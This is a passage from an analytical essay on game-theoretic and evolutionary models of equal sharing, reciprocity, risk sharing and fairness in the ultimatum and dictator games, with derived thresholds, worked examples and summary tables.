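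The same condition exposes a weakness in the model as an explanation of *equal* sharing. Suppose there are 15 units, and 5 would keep the partner just as healthy as half, or 7.5. A proposer who could choose any division would give 5 and keep 10. Half is the smallest sufficient gift only when a is exactly 2θ, the case that Mazzolini and Celani solve first. Elsewhere in the range, the proposer gives half because every smaller gift the model allows is too little. The model therefore explains why a selfish player would feed a partner, but the 50–50 split results from the limited set of divisions available to her.

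The assumption that health is binary matters for a similar reason. If a half-fed partner could still gather something, each increase in the gift would let him gather a little more, and half would no longer be a special amount to give. Mazzolini and Celani suggest adding intermediate states of health, finer divisions and more than two players, although they expect these versions to need numerical methods.

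They also tried replacing the dictator's choice with an ultimatum, so that the bystander could reject the proposed division, but the optimal strategies stayed the same. A rejection leaves both players without food and both exhausted, so a bystander who wants only food accepts 2.5 units as readily as 5. Responders in real ultimatum games would reject many such offers, so the veto is one case in which people clearly behave differently from the model's players.

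### A stake in the partner

Biologists have several names for helping a partner because one benefits from the partner's continued wellbeing. *Game theory in biology*, a review, credits Connor with the term pseudo-reciprocity. It explains that, unlike in reciprocity, the helper doesn't have to worry much about cheating, because the partner provides the benefit while looking after its own interests. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* lists other names, including interdependence and partnership. It gives the example of organisms that live in a tree's shade and so have an interest in its survival, whether or not the tree can detect their help.

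Mazzolini and Celani's equal sharers fit this description only in part. Player 1 has a stake in player 2's health, but its size depends on what he will do with the food he gathers. In the running example, his leftovers alone don't make feeding him worthwhile, as the selfish equilibrium shows. She feeds him because she expects him to share too, and he shares because he benefits from keeping her healthy, so neither is rewarding the other for past behavior.

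Mazzolini and Celani stress another contrast with the usual theory of reciprocity, in which a helper loses c, the receiver gains b, and helping can be stable only if γ is greater than c/b. When a proposer moves from the selfish to the equal split, she loses aδ/2 and the bystander gains aδ/2, so c = b and no γ below 1 would be enough. This slightly understates the case for reciprocity, because it counts only the food that changes hands today. If we also count the meals that a healthy partner can gather later, the receiver gains more than the giver loses. The comparison does show that all the gains from sharing come from the state link, since dividing the food differently doesn't create any more of it today.

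The model's assumptions favor that link, since each player has only one possible partner and one selfish act at the wrong time can ruin both permanently. Dependence on a partner had much less effect in a different evolutionary model, *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*. Substantial helping evolved in groups of two when individuals could reciprocate, but very little evolved when they could not, even though interdependence is strongest in the smallest groups. An agreement can also reduce future payoffs by changing the state of the game. In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) model a resource that an agreement between the players depletes, so a deal now may leave less to divide later.

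### Handing health over to chance

Mazzolini and Celani gradually weaken the link between eating and gathering to test whether it sustains equal sharing. As in the farmer's case, with probability η a random draw, rather than the meal, determines a player's next health. The draw makes her healthy with probability ρ.

They found the new threshold for γ numerically and gave no formula, but one follows from their equations by the same check of a single departure.

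Suppose again that both players normally share equally. Let D be the amount by which a player's expected total is higher when a round opens with a healthy proposer than when it opens with an exhausted one. A healthy proposer brings each player a/2 today. Both of them eat, which also improves the prospects for the next round. With probability 1 − η, the next proposer's health depends on that meal: healthy after eating, exhausted after going without. With probability η it comes from the random draw, which is the same in both cases and cancels out. Therefore

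D = a/2 + γ(1 − η)D, so D = a/(2[1 − γ(1 − η)]).

A proposer who keeps the larger share once gains aδ/2. She also lowers the chance that her partner is healthy tomorrow by 1 − η, which matters to her if he is the next proposer. For player 1, sharing is better if

aδ/2 < γ(1 − η)(1 − q)D.

This is the earlier condition with γ(1 − η) wherever γ used to stand. The threshold for equal sharing, γ*, is therefore

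γ* = 2δ/[(1 − η)(1 − |s| + 2δ)].

In the running example with s = 0 and γ = 0.75, the future benefit of feeding the partner falls from 7.5 units at η = 0 to 3.2 at η = 0.25 and 1.5 at η = 0.5. Sharing always means giving up 2.5 units, and the benefit equals this loss at η = 1/3. The benefit falls so quickly because chance makes the meal less likely to decide the partner's health tomorrow, and also because a partner who goes hungry may recover later through a lucky draw, so the damage is no longer permanent.

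The formula has the properties that Mazzolini and Celani report for their numerical solution. The threshold it gives equals their exact one at η = 0 and rises with η until it reaches 1. The formula doesn't contain ρ, which they found in tests had no effect on the threshold. It gives the following values for the four pairs of s and δ whose thresholds they plotted.

| s | δ | γ* at η = 0 | γ* at η = 0.25 | γ* at η = 0.5 | η at which γ* reaches 1 |
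|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | none | 0.33 |

Since γ is always below 1, equal sharing has gone by the value of η in the last column, however patient the players are. In the third row this happens when chance decides health only half the time. In general, equal sharing cannot survive once η reaches

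(1 − |s|)/(1 − |s| + 2δ).

In any game with a fixed δ, equal sharing ends before health is fully random (η = 1). At δ = 0.05 with even roles, for instance, it ends at η = 0.91. Mazzolini and Celani write that selfishness becomes the only solution at η = 1. This is correct for the model as a whole, because when δ is very small, sharing takes so little from the sharer that it can last almost to η = 1.

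Randomness affects the decision to share exactly as impatience does. A player with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5 makes the same choice as a player with γ = 0.45 in a world where food always determines health. This is because the effect of today's meal reaches the next round with probability 1 − η, the one after that with probability (1 − η)², and so on, just as the game itself continues with probability γ, then γ². The selfish and exploitation regions shift by the same rule. Two players who make the same choice can still have very different amounts to eat, because a game that ends provides no more food, while a random draw may leave a player healthy.

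If people share less after an experimenter adds randomness, they may be responding to the weaker link between sharing and future payoffs, or the added uncertainty may have made them discount the future more. In the model, researchers can't infer which motive is at work from the sharing decision alone.

At η = 1, the next state is equally likely to be good or bad after either split, so keeping the larger share yields exactly aδ/2 more than sharing equally, whatever the other parameters are. Mazzolini and Celani prove this result. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) similarly concludes that, in evolving populations, changes from one game to another cannot promote cooperation if the next game doesn't depend on what the players did.

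The ordinary dictator game is a special case of the model in which player 1 is always the proposer (s = 1), health is fully random (η = 1) and every draw comes up healthy (ρ = 1). She divides the same amount of food with a passive partner every time. She would be selfish even without the randomness, because her partner never gathers and she gains nothing from his health. At s = 1, the threshold is already 1 when η = 0. A dictator experiment therefore removes the state link by assigning fixed roles.

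### Adding guilt

Mazzolini and Celani's players are indifferent to inequality. We can add the guilt parameter β from Fehr and Schmidt's formula to each round's payoff to see how a player who actually dislikes being ahead would behave.

A proposer who keeps the larger share gains aδ/2 in food and ends up ahead by aδ. The gap costs her βaδ, so her net gain is

aδ/2 − βaδ = (a/2) × δ(1 − 2β).

For her, keeping is as tempting as it would be for a selfish player facing an inequity strength of δ(1 − 2β). If both players share equally there are no gaps, so the value of sharing in the future is the same as before. The threshold for a player with β below 1/2 becomes

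γ* = 2δ(1 − 2β)/[(1 − η)(1 − |s| + 2δ(1 − 2β))].

The envy parameter α is absent because neither gets less than the other while both share. The food condition still uses the original δ, since guilt doesn't change how much the bystander has to eat.

With s = 0, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.75, a selfish player shares equally until η reaches 0.33, a player with β = 0.25 until 0.56, and one with β = 0.45 until 0.88. All three keep the larger share when η = 1, the fully random case. A player with β above 1/2 shares equally at any η, and one with β of exactly 1/2 is indifferent between the splits when η = 1. So players share equally in the fully random case only if β is at least 1/2, the same cut-off as in a one-shot dictator game.

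An experimenter could rule out future income as the motive without making health fully random (η = 1). With s = 0 and δ = 0.5, a selfish player already loses more by sharing equally at η = 0.6 than she can gain from it. But at η = 1, the prediction no longer depends on a player's γ or on what she expects her partner to do, neither of which the experimenter may know. Below η = 1, a player may keep the larger share simply because she expects her partner to do so, which is the selfish equilibrium described earlier.

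Full randomness therefore separates the two explanations most clearly, but the calculation assumes that people feel guilty about the gap in each round. They may instead compare running totals. If each player proposes about half the time and always keeps the larger share when proposing, the totals will tend to even out over many rounds, and someone who dislikes inequality could be content to take turns being ahead. Equal sharing would then disappear at η = 1 even among people with a high β. An experiment in which the same pair plays many rounds would need a way to distinguish this from selfishness, such as fixing one person as the proposer.

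### Players without a memory

All these results rest on the assumption that players use Markov strategies, meaning that they respond only to the present state. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines these as strategies that depend only on past events that still affect payoffs. In the sharing model, players therefore take a partner's exhaustion into account but ignore its cause. A player who went hungry because her partner was greedy acts the same way on her next turn as one who went hungry through bad luck.

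Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly for its simplicity. It rules out equilibria in which each player pays attention to some past event only because the others do. It also lets a modeller isolate the effect of the state, as Mazzolini and Celani need to do. If their players could remember, a player might split equally to preserve his partner's health or to avoid retaliation, and changing η would affect only the first motive.

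Another argument for ignoring the past applies to games like this one, where only one player decides at a time. In *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) add small private shocks to the players' payoffs, so that a player is almost never exactly indifferent between two actions. She will then react to a past event that is otherwise irrelevant only if a later player will also react to it, and that player needs the same kind of reason. If memories are limited, some player is the last who can react to the event. She has no reason to do so, and therefore neither does anyone before her. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that only Markov equilibria survive the shocks when at most one player has an unlimited memory. The result also covers players who know the whole past but use strategies that look back only a limited number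 of rounds.

The argument gives some support to the model for players that follow short, simple rules, as vampire bats may do. It gives much less support for people, who can hold a grudge for years and who, as the trust game shows, repay kindness even when there is no later round.

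## When reciprocity can replace a broken link

Mazzolini and Celani's players stop sharing once chance determines everyone's health. But they have no memory, so they cannot repay a generous partner or refuse a greedy one. People can do both, so direct reciprocity might keep them sharing even when sharing no longer affects their future health. This works only if both players are worse off when sharing stops, which may not be true when they are simply dividing food.

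### The threat to stop

A trigger strategy is the simplest way to turn memory into a threat. A player who uses one cooperates until somebody fails to, and then never cooperates again. Suppose each of two players can pay a cost c in every round to give the other a larger benefit b. If both always help, each earns b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. A player who stops helping still collects b in that round, but nothing afterwards. She therefore keeps helping if

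(b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b, which means γ ≥ c/b.

If helping costs $1 and is worth $2 to the partner, reciprocity can sustain helping only if the chance of another round is at least one half. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives essentially the same condition for direct reciprocity. The threat to stop helping is credible because a player who expects no more help has no reason to give any. The threat fails if the players know which round is the last. Nobody helps in that round, so nobody would lose future help by refusing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

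### Why the threat is empty for a pure transfer

Suppose health is fully random (η = 1) and, for simplicity, every draw is healthy. A coin toss picks the proposer, who always brings back 10 units of food. If both players share, each gets 5 units a round. If neither does, each gets 7.5 units half the time and 2.5 the other half, which is also 5 on average. A proposer who breaks an agreement to share therefore gains 2.5 units today, and the punishment, that neither player shares in later rounds, doesn't lower her expected payoff. As the previous section noted, no γ below 1 is high enough to sustain sharing when c equals b.

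A more elaborate agreement wouldn't help. A player who always keeps the larger share gets at least what she would get if both were selfish, because her partner can never leave her less than the selfish leftover. Any agreement must therefore be worth at least that much to each player at every point in the game. But chance fixes the total amount of food, so one player can get more only if the other gets less. Each player's future is therefore worth exactly what it would be if both were selfish, whatever has happened so far, and a proposer who shares loses 2.5 units without gaining anything later. This proof assumes that both players have the same γ and that an extra unit of food is worth the same to them however much they already have.

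Equal sharing doesn't work when the roles are uneven either. If player 1 is the proposer 90 percent of the time and both players are selfish, she gets 7 units a round and player 2 gets only 3. He would like an agreement to share equally, but she would lose from it.

### A weak state link is enough

The threat works again if any part of the state link survives. Suppose the random draw replaces the meal half the time (η = 0.5) and is good half the time (ρ = 0.5). If both players always share, the proposer is healthy in half of rounds in the long run. If neither shares, this falls to a third, because the role often goes to the player who went hungry. Selfishness therefore reduces total food, so both players have something to lose.

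At γ = 0.75, a healthy proposer in the running example can expect 14 units in total if both keep sharing. If she keeps the larger share and both are selfish from then on, she can expect 13.8. So she shares, although without memory she would have stopped at η = 1/3. When both players are equally likely to propose, comparing the two totals gives the general condition

γ(1 − η)[1 + 2δ + γηρ/(1 − γ)] ≥ 2δ.

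At η = 0.9, with the same ρ and δ, equal sharing requires a γ of about 0.95. The last term in the brackets grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so patient enough players can share equally at any η below 1, provided that some of the random draws are good. At η = 1 the left side is zero, so they cannot share equally however patient they are. Memory therefore lets patient players sustain equal sharing unless health is completely random, whereas without memory mostly random health was enough to end it.

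### Smoothing good and bad luck

Sharing continues even under complete randomness if utility is concave, meaning each extra unit adds less to a player's utility than the one before. Such a player dislikes risk but can still be entirely selfish.

Suppose two players have an equal chance of winning a prize of 1 in each round, and utility is the square root of what a player receives. If they always split the prize equally, each has a utility of √0.5, or about 0.707, per round. Without sharing, a player's utility is 1 when she wins and 0 when she loses, an average of 0.5. Each player receives the same amount on average either way, but sharing makes that amount steadier from round to round.

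A winner who keeps the whole prize gains 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 today. If the sharing then stops for good, she loses 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207 in every later round. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if

0.293 ≤ 0.207 × γ/(1 − γ), which means γ ≥ 0.586.

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) uses this example to show that equal sharing can fail. At γ = 0.5, keeping the prize once and then living without sharing is worth 1.5, while sharing forever is worth only 1.41.

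In *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, Laczó (2008) derives the threshold for any concave utility function as the loss from sharing today divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in each later round. She proves that, if the players' combined income is constant, the threshold falls as utility becomes more concave. With the fourth root instead of the square root, it is 0.32. As utility gets closer to a straight line, the threshold approaches 1, as in the pure-transfer case. Laczó also shows that, with constant combined income, riskier individual incomes can make equal sharing easier to sustain. An experimenter who adds chance to the players' incomes may therefore strengthen reciprocity as a reason to share while removing another reason.

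How much this matters in a laboratory depends on people's other income. If each player also has 10 units of other income to consume in every round, winning or losing the prize hardly changes how much she values another unit. The square-root threshold then rises from 0.59 to 0.99, and few experiments last long enough to meet it. But people who judge the prize separately from their other income could still want to smooth it.

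The two selfish reasons for sharing respond in opposite ways to the inequity strength δ. With even roles and η = 0, increasing δ from 0.5 to 1 raises the state-link threshold from 0.50 to 0.67, because keeping becomes more tempting. With fully random roles, healthy players and square-root utility, the same change lowers the threshold from 0.87 to 0.59, because going without a share becomes much worse. An experimenter could vary δ to help tell the two reasons apart.

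A dislike of inequality can also give reciprocity something to work with. Return to the pure transfer, but give both players the envy and guilt parameters α and β. Mutual selfishness still brings in the same food on average, but now it also makes each player suffer from being ahead in some rounds and behind in others. For β below 1/2, a trigger strategy sustains equal sharing if

γ ≥ (1 − 2β)/(1 + α − β).

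With the average estimates from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, α = 0.47 and β = 0.33, the threshold is only 0.30. Someone with these preferences would keep everything in a one-shot dictator game, yet might share equally with a regular partner even though sharing cannot raise either person's earnings. So if people stop sharing when an experimenter removes future interactions, future income need not have been their motive.

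### Insurance without a contract

Economists use the same reasoning to explain gifts between households that have no formal insurance and no court to enforce promises. In *Reciprocity without commitment*, Coate and Ravallion (1993) modelled two self-interested households with independent incomes and worked out the best arrangement that the threat of withdrawal could sustain. Transfers in their model depend only on the households' current incomes.

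This literature also shows that players who are too impatient to share equally can still share a smaller amount. In the square-root example at γ = 0.5, the winner will give away 0.36 of the prize but not half. Keeping 0.64 is worth 0.8 to her today, and the arrangement is worth an average of 0.7 in each later round. Together, these just match the 1.5 she would get by breaking the arrangement. At γ = 0.2 she will still give about 0.05. Kocherlakota shows that with this kind of utility, some sharing is always possible if the alternative is sometimes to have nothing. An experiment that allows only an equal or a very unequal split would miss this gradual decline in sharing.

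Players can do better still if transfers depend on the past. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) analyses arrangements in which a household that helps today can receive more later, somewhat like a lender but without a written debt. When tested on three Indian villages, the model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income, but wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that under the best such arrangement, people eventually share risk fully if they are patient enough, but never do if they are less patient.

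None of these models guarantees that people will share. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024) note in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond* that living without mutual insurance is always a possible outcome.

People also might not carry out a permanent punishment, since both households would gain by making peace. Ligon and colleagues interpret the punishment as a breakdown of trust, and add that a temporary exclusion wouldn't substantially change their description of the best arrangement. But a temporary exclusion does make breaking an agreement more attractive. In the square-root example, if the players return to sharing after two rounds of punishment, the threshold for γ rises from 0.59 to 0.79. With only one round, equal sharing is impossible at any γ.

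Ligon and colleagues also allow for direct penalties, such as a reprimand from a village council. A large enough penalty could make people share even if they were indifferent to risk and never met again. The effect of savings is less certain. People who can store food need a partner less, but they can also pledge some of their savings as a guarantee.

### Helping a partner whose success benefits you

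Pseudo-reciprocity means investing in a partner whose own success benefits you, so the partner doesn't need to return the favor. *The Benefits of Mutualism* (Connor, 1995) treats it and reciprocity as separate forms of investment in another organism. *I'll get mine, Jack* (Harvard Gazette, 2010) describes a similar theory of symbiosis, in which organisms benefit from a healthy host as employees benefit from a healthy company, and no rewards or punishments are needed.

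Roberts's work on interdependence expresses the idea as a stake, the fraction of the partner's gain that comes back to the helper. The helper gains if the stake times b exceeds c. In a pure transfer, b equals c, so the stake would have to be above 1, meaning the partner would have to pass back more than it received. The farmer from the earlier sections can profit with a stake of one half only because the $5 of grain he gives up lets his neighbour grow an expected $20 of crops.

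In nature, reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity are hard to separate. A blog post on vampire-bat research, *New paper* (2023), calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. A fed partner is more likely to survive to return the favour, so health can affect how much reciprocity is worth. Similarly, *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free nor based on maximal conflict* (2016) argues that because members of stable social groups depend on one another, some of the help between them is self-serving even before anyone repays it.

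### When behaviour chooses the next game

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) combines memory with a state link. In a stochastic game, the players' actions, chance or both can determine which game they play next. In the simplest version, two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. Helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2 in the good game or 1.2 in the bad one. The players play the good game next if both have just helped, and the bad one otherwise.

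Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which individuals tended to copy more successful strategies and occasionally made mistakes. Cooperation became common in the stochastic game, but not when the players were always in the good game or always in the bad one. The successful strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise.

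Three rounds are enough to see why. If both players always cooperate in the good game, each earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A player who defects in the first round earns 2. In the second round, both players defect in the bad game and earn nothing. In the third, they cooperate, still in the bad game, and earn 0.2 each before returning to the good one, so the defector's total is 2.2. If they had stayed in the good game throughout, the same moves would have earned the defector 1 in the third round and 3 in total, the same as always cooperating.

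When the future counts almost as much as the present, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if

(2q₂ − q₀)b₁ + (1 − 2q₂ + q₀)b₂ ≥ 2c.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the benefits in the good and bad games, q₂ is the chance of playing the good game after both players cooperate, and q₀ is the chance after both defect. If the players' actions don't affect which game comes next, q₂ equals q₀, and the average benefit must be at least twice the cost. If a coin toss decides the game, the average benefit is 1.6 and the cost is 1, so the strategy fails.

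The formula also applies when the link weakens gradually. If a coin toss replaces the players' actions with probability η, the left side is 2.8 − 1.2η, and the strategy is stable until η reaches two thirds.

Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules by which the number of cooperators could determine the next game with certainty. Players spent more time in the good game under six of the rules, but cooperated substantially under only two. Both of these led to the good game after mutual cooperation and the bad game after mutual defection, and it didn't matter which game followed when only one player defected. In a four-player version, cooperation reached 90 percent when any defection immediately made the next game much less valuable, but only 15 percent when the game was always at its most valuable.

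Cooperation is still possible, however, when the next game is fully random. In the coin-toss version, trigger strategies could sustain it for any γ of at least 1/1.6, or 0.625, if nobody made mistakes. Each act of help gives the recipient more than the helper loses, so the players lose that surplus when help stops. An equal split of food creates no such surplus unless the food improves someone's health or the players want to even out good and bad luck. Cooperation in a random prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about whether people would split a fixed sum equally under the same conditions.

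Players can also use the current state as a record of past choices. If only mutual cooperation leads to the good game, a player in that game knows that both players cooperated last time. She can cooperate in the good game and defect in the bad one, which punishes defection without requiring her to remember it. Players may therefore still be able to reciprocate in an experiment that hides past choices but shows the current state. Choosing the next game at random prevents this, because the state then gives no information about what anyone did.

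### Which links have to go

For selfish players, the prediction depends on what today's split can still change.

| What the split can affect | Can equal sharing continue? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no next round | No |
| Only a partner's health, with no memory | Yes, up to a limit on η |
| A partner's health and behaviour, with even roles | Yes, at any η below 1 if γ is high enough |
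| Only a partner's behaviour, with a fixed total and linear utility | No |
| Only a partner's behaviour, with concave utility | Yes, if γ is high enough |
| Penalties from other people | Yes, if they are large enough |

Ending the relationship removes every future consequence of a split except penalties from others. If the experimenter wants the players to continue to later rounds, she has to make the next state fully random and keep players' past splits from affecting how anyone treats them afterward. She could do the second by pairing strangers anonymously in each round and hiding everyone's record.

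If the same two people stay together, how they are paid also matters. When they receive their total earnings over many rounds, good and bad luck even out without any sharing. If they are paid for only one randomly chosen round, they still face the risk of bad luck, which gives them a selfish reason to share.

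## Evolutionary models of fairness with and without repeated contact

The models so far assume that players have certain motives and predict what they will do. Evolutionary models try to explain how those motives, or habits that look like them, could have become common. They start with a population whose members follow different rules. The rules that earn more become more common, even if nobody in the population wants money, because offspring inherit them or because people copy those who do well.

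A motive can therefore differ from the reason it became common. A woman may share because she dislikes being ahead, and that dislike may be common because it brought her ancestors favours in return. If an experimenter removes the link between her sharing and her future income, she will still share, even though such a link produced the motive.

### When past acceptances are known

Most of these models use the ultimatum game. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, start with a version that allows only two offers, for example $4 or $1 out of $10. Greedy players offer $1 and accept either amount. Fair players offer $4 and refuse $1. Soft players offer $4 but would accept $1.

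Each pair plays twice, once in each role. Two fair players earn $10 each. A soft player among fair players also earns $10, because nobody offers her $1. Selection therefore does not remove soft players, and their numbers can drift upwards by chance. A greedy player earns $4 from a fair partner but $13 from a soft one. Once soft players make up more than two thirds of a population of fair and soft players, greedy players can invade and eventually replace everyone else.

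Now suppose proposers sometimes find out that a responder has accepted a low offer before, and then offer her a little less than $4. Even if this cut is very small, soft players earn less than fair ones, so they no longer accumulate and make it possible for a few greedy players to take over. Greedy players can still take over if they are already common. If the average cut is 50 cents, they need to start as more than 65 percent of a population of greedy and fair players.

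Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any minimum demand. A proposer offered either her usual amount or the smallest amount she knew the responder had accepted, whichever was lower. Occasionally she tested a slightly lower offer. When nobody learned about past deals, offers and demands fell close to zero. As more players heard about each accepted deal, both rose towards half. This did not require the same two players to meet again, because a responder who refused a low offer got better offers from other people later, as long as they could learn which offers she had accepted.

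The exact figure of half comes from a further assumption by Nowak and colleagues, who allowed only players whose offer and demand add up to no more than the whole pie. A player who demands 60 percent as a responder can then offer at most 40 percent as a proposer, so players like this would reject each other's offers. The highest demand a whole population can make and still accept its own offers is half. Without the restriction, a responder whose demand is fully known in effect makes the offer, and evolution leads proposers to give away almost everything. Nowak and colleagues mention this, and André and Baumard, whose own theory is discussed below, have objected that the fair result depends on the restriction. In the model, reputation raises offers above zero and the restriction stops them at half. A restriction also kept offers from passing half in Mazzolini and Celani's model, where the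 proposer had only two divisions to choose from.

### Refusing low offers without a reputation

Responders lose nothing by being willing to refuse low offers if nobody makes such offers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, used this to explain how generous offers could last among strangers who know nothing about each other. In their simulations, proposers and responders divide a pie of 40 units and gradually shift towards strategies that have been earning more. A small fraction of players make mistakes and learn a strategy suited to some other game.

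Suppose nearly all proposers offer 9 of 40 units. Responders who would accept 1 unit then earn almost the same as those who insist on 9, so mistakes can keep a fair number of the latter in the population. A proposer who offers 8 keeps 32 units rather than 31, but she earns less on average if more than one responder in 32 refuses. Offering 1 unit would let her keep 39, but she earns less on average if more than about a fifth refuse.

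Whether the stubborn responders survive depends on which side makes more mistakes. Starting from populations in which every strategy was equally common, Gale and colleagues obtained these results:

| Responders' error rate compared with proposers' | Most common offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| A tenth as high | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth as high | 1 |

They argue that responders can be expected to make more errors than proposers, since a responder facing a tiny offer loses little by making a mistake. When they made errors rarer at higher stakes, the most common offer was 9 in every error setting they reported.

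Nine units is 22.5 percent, well short of half. Gale and colleagues do not want the paper remembered for this number, because other assumptions about mistakes produce other numbers. But an equal split was hard to reach. The outcome barely changed even when up to 95 percent of the mistaken players chose exactly half. They explain the higher offers in laboratories by suggesting that people bring norms from everyday bargaining, where power is more evenly divided. They also expect that, over a very long time, random shocks would bring offers down to the minimum. The model gives good reason to believe that refusals can persist without reputation, but much less reason to believe that equal offers can.

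Competition within a small group is another reason to refuse low offers. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, let preferences evolve instead of strategies. Players act rationally on their preferences, but only the money they earn determines which preferences spread. If a responder in a group of N people accepts a share x of the pie, her income rises by x and the group's average income rises by 1/N of the pie. Her income rises relative to the average only if x is greater than 1/N, so selection favours refusing anything less.

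In a group of two, a responder should refuse any offer below half. In a group of N, the cut-off is 1/N of the total, so when $10 is divided it is $2 in a group of five and ten cents in a group of 100. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the argument works only for very small groups. A proposer who knows the cut-off has no reason to offer more than that, so the argument predicts an equal split only when two people compete only with each other.

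Rand, Tarnita and colleagues showed in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013) that fairness can also evolve when chance plays a large part in which strategies spread. Their players sometimes copy a less successful strategy by mistake, and new strategies keep appearing through random mutation. A responder who refuses $1 out of $10 loses $1 but costs the proposer $9, which helps her strategy compete with the proposer's. This relative advantage matters when selection is weak. Frequent mutation helps generous proposers because responders' demands vary more, and a higher offer is more likely to be accepted.

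Over a range of settings, average offers in the model lay between 30 and 50 percent and average demands between 25 and 40 percent, much as in experiments. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the average offer would be half if payoffs had no influence and every offer from nothing to the whole pie were equally common. Weak selection lowers the average from there, so it passes through the human range on the way to zero. The distribution of offers is a harder test, because real proposers cluster at exactly half and neither weak selection nor frequent mutation favors that offer in particular.

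The size of the pie can also be random. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, list random resource allocation among the mechanisms by which fairness can emerge in the ultimatum game. A random pie gives someone who wants only money no new reason to be generous, so any effect on fairness has to come from the way strategies spread. For example, people may copy a player who happened to receive several large pies, even if her strategy was poor.

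### Equality or reciprocity

These models explain why people might refuse unequal offers, but they don't show that people would come to dislike inequality in general. In *Reciprocity*, Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007) model how preferences evolve among people who play ultimatum and dictator games. The preferences, taken from Falk and Fischbacher's model, have two parts, equity and intentions. Each person has the same preferences in both games, and material success alone determines which preferences spread. A strong preference for reciprocity evolved, but little interest in equity as such.

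The dictator game probably accounts for much of the difference. A responder known to resent unkind offers can get better ones in the ultimatum game. That resentment costs her nothing as a dictator, since her recipient has done nothing to her, but a dislike of being ahead costs a dictator money every time. Berninghaus and colleagues add that if the two concerns cannot evolve separately, both can survive at levels that depend on how often people play each game. If they can evolve separately, the result fits rejections in the ultimatum game much better than it fits equal splits in the dictator game.

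A dislike of inequality can do better if it affects whom people deal with. *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ahmed and Karlapalem, 2014) models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has a fixed type, cooperator or defector, and an inherited sensitivity to inequality, from 0 to 5. The larger the gap between two players' accumulated payoffs, and the more sensitive they are, the less likely they are to play each other. If the gap is 1 and the partner's sensitivity is 0, a player with a sensitivity of 0.5 plays about 60 percent of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 5 plays less than 1 percent of the time.

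Defectors do well at first by exploiting cooperators. This makes them richer than their victims, who then avoid them and play with other cooperators at their own level. In a typical run with 250 players and a cost of helping equal to 45 percent of the benefit, cooperators made up at least three quarters of the population most of the time. But once nearly everyone cooperated, the less sensitive players had a slight advantage because they turned down fewer games. In one stretch of 400 generations, average sensitivity among cooperators fell from 4.2 to 0.3, and the share of cooperators fell from 84 to 8 percent. Cooperation later recovered by chance. In runs where the cost of helping was at least half the benefit, cooperation disappeared.

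Ahmed and Karlapalem describe cooperation among players who have no explicit memory of past play, but a partner's accumulated payoff is still a rough record of what that partner has done. The players also avoid unequal partners rather than give anything up to equalize payoffs, so the model supports a narrower trait than the inequity aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

### Choosing a partner

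André and Baumard (2011), in *The Evolution of Fairness in a Biological Market*, explain fair division by people's freedom to find another partner. In a simple version of the argument, a responder can turn down an offer and meet a new partner in the next round. A proposer who wants only money offers just enough to keep her from leaving, which is γ times what she can expect from the next encounter.

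If a coin toss decides who proposes in her next encounter, she can expect half the pie. The offer today is therefore γ/2, or $4.50 out of $10 at γ = 0.9, and it approaches half as γ approaches 1. If she will always be a responder, she gains nothing by leaving. Each partner can offer her slightly less than the next one would, so the offer falls to zero. More generally, the offer as a share of the pie is γ times her chance of being the proposer next time. If she proposes in one encounter in ten, she gets 90 cents.

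The equal split in this model results from the bargaining itself, since the model allows other divisions. It depends on both people having equally good alternatives. In *Partner Choice Creates Fairness in Humans*, Debove, André and Baumard (2015) also found, using a mathematical model, simulations and an experiment, that partner choice led to equal division only when the players' outside options were equal.

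In the partner choice account, a generous proposer is rewarded immediately, because the responder stays and the deal goes through. The two don't have to meet again, and nobody has to remember what they did. Ruling out later contact therefore doesn't remove this reason for generosity if the responder can still leave. The dictator game does remove it, because the recipient can't leave. If dictators still split equally, partner choice can explain this only indirectly, by having produced a taste for equal division that people keep even when nobody can leave.

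### Bargaining with the same partner

The previous section showed that the threat to stop sharing is empty when two players take turns dividing a fixed amount of food. In the ultimatum game, however, refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a regular partner can lower a greedy proposer's payoff.

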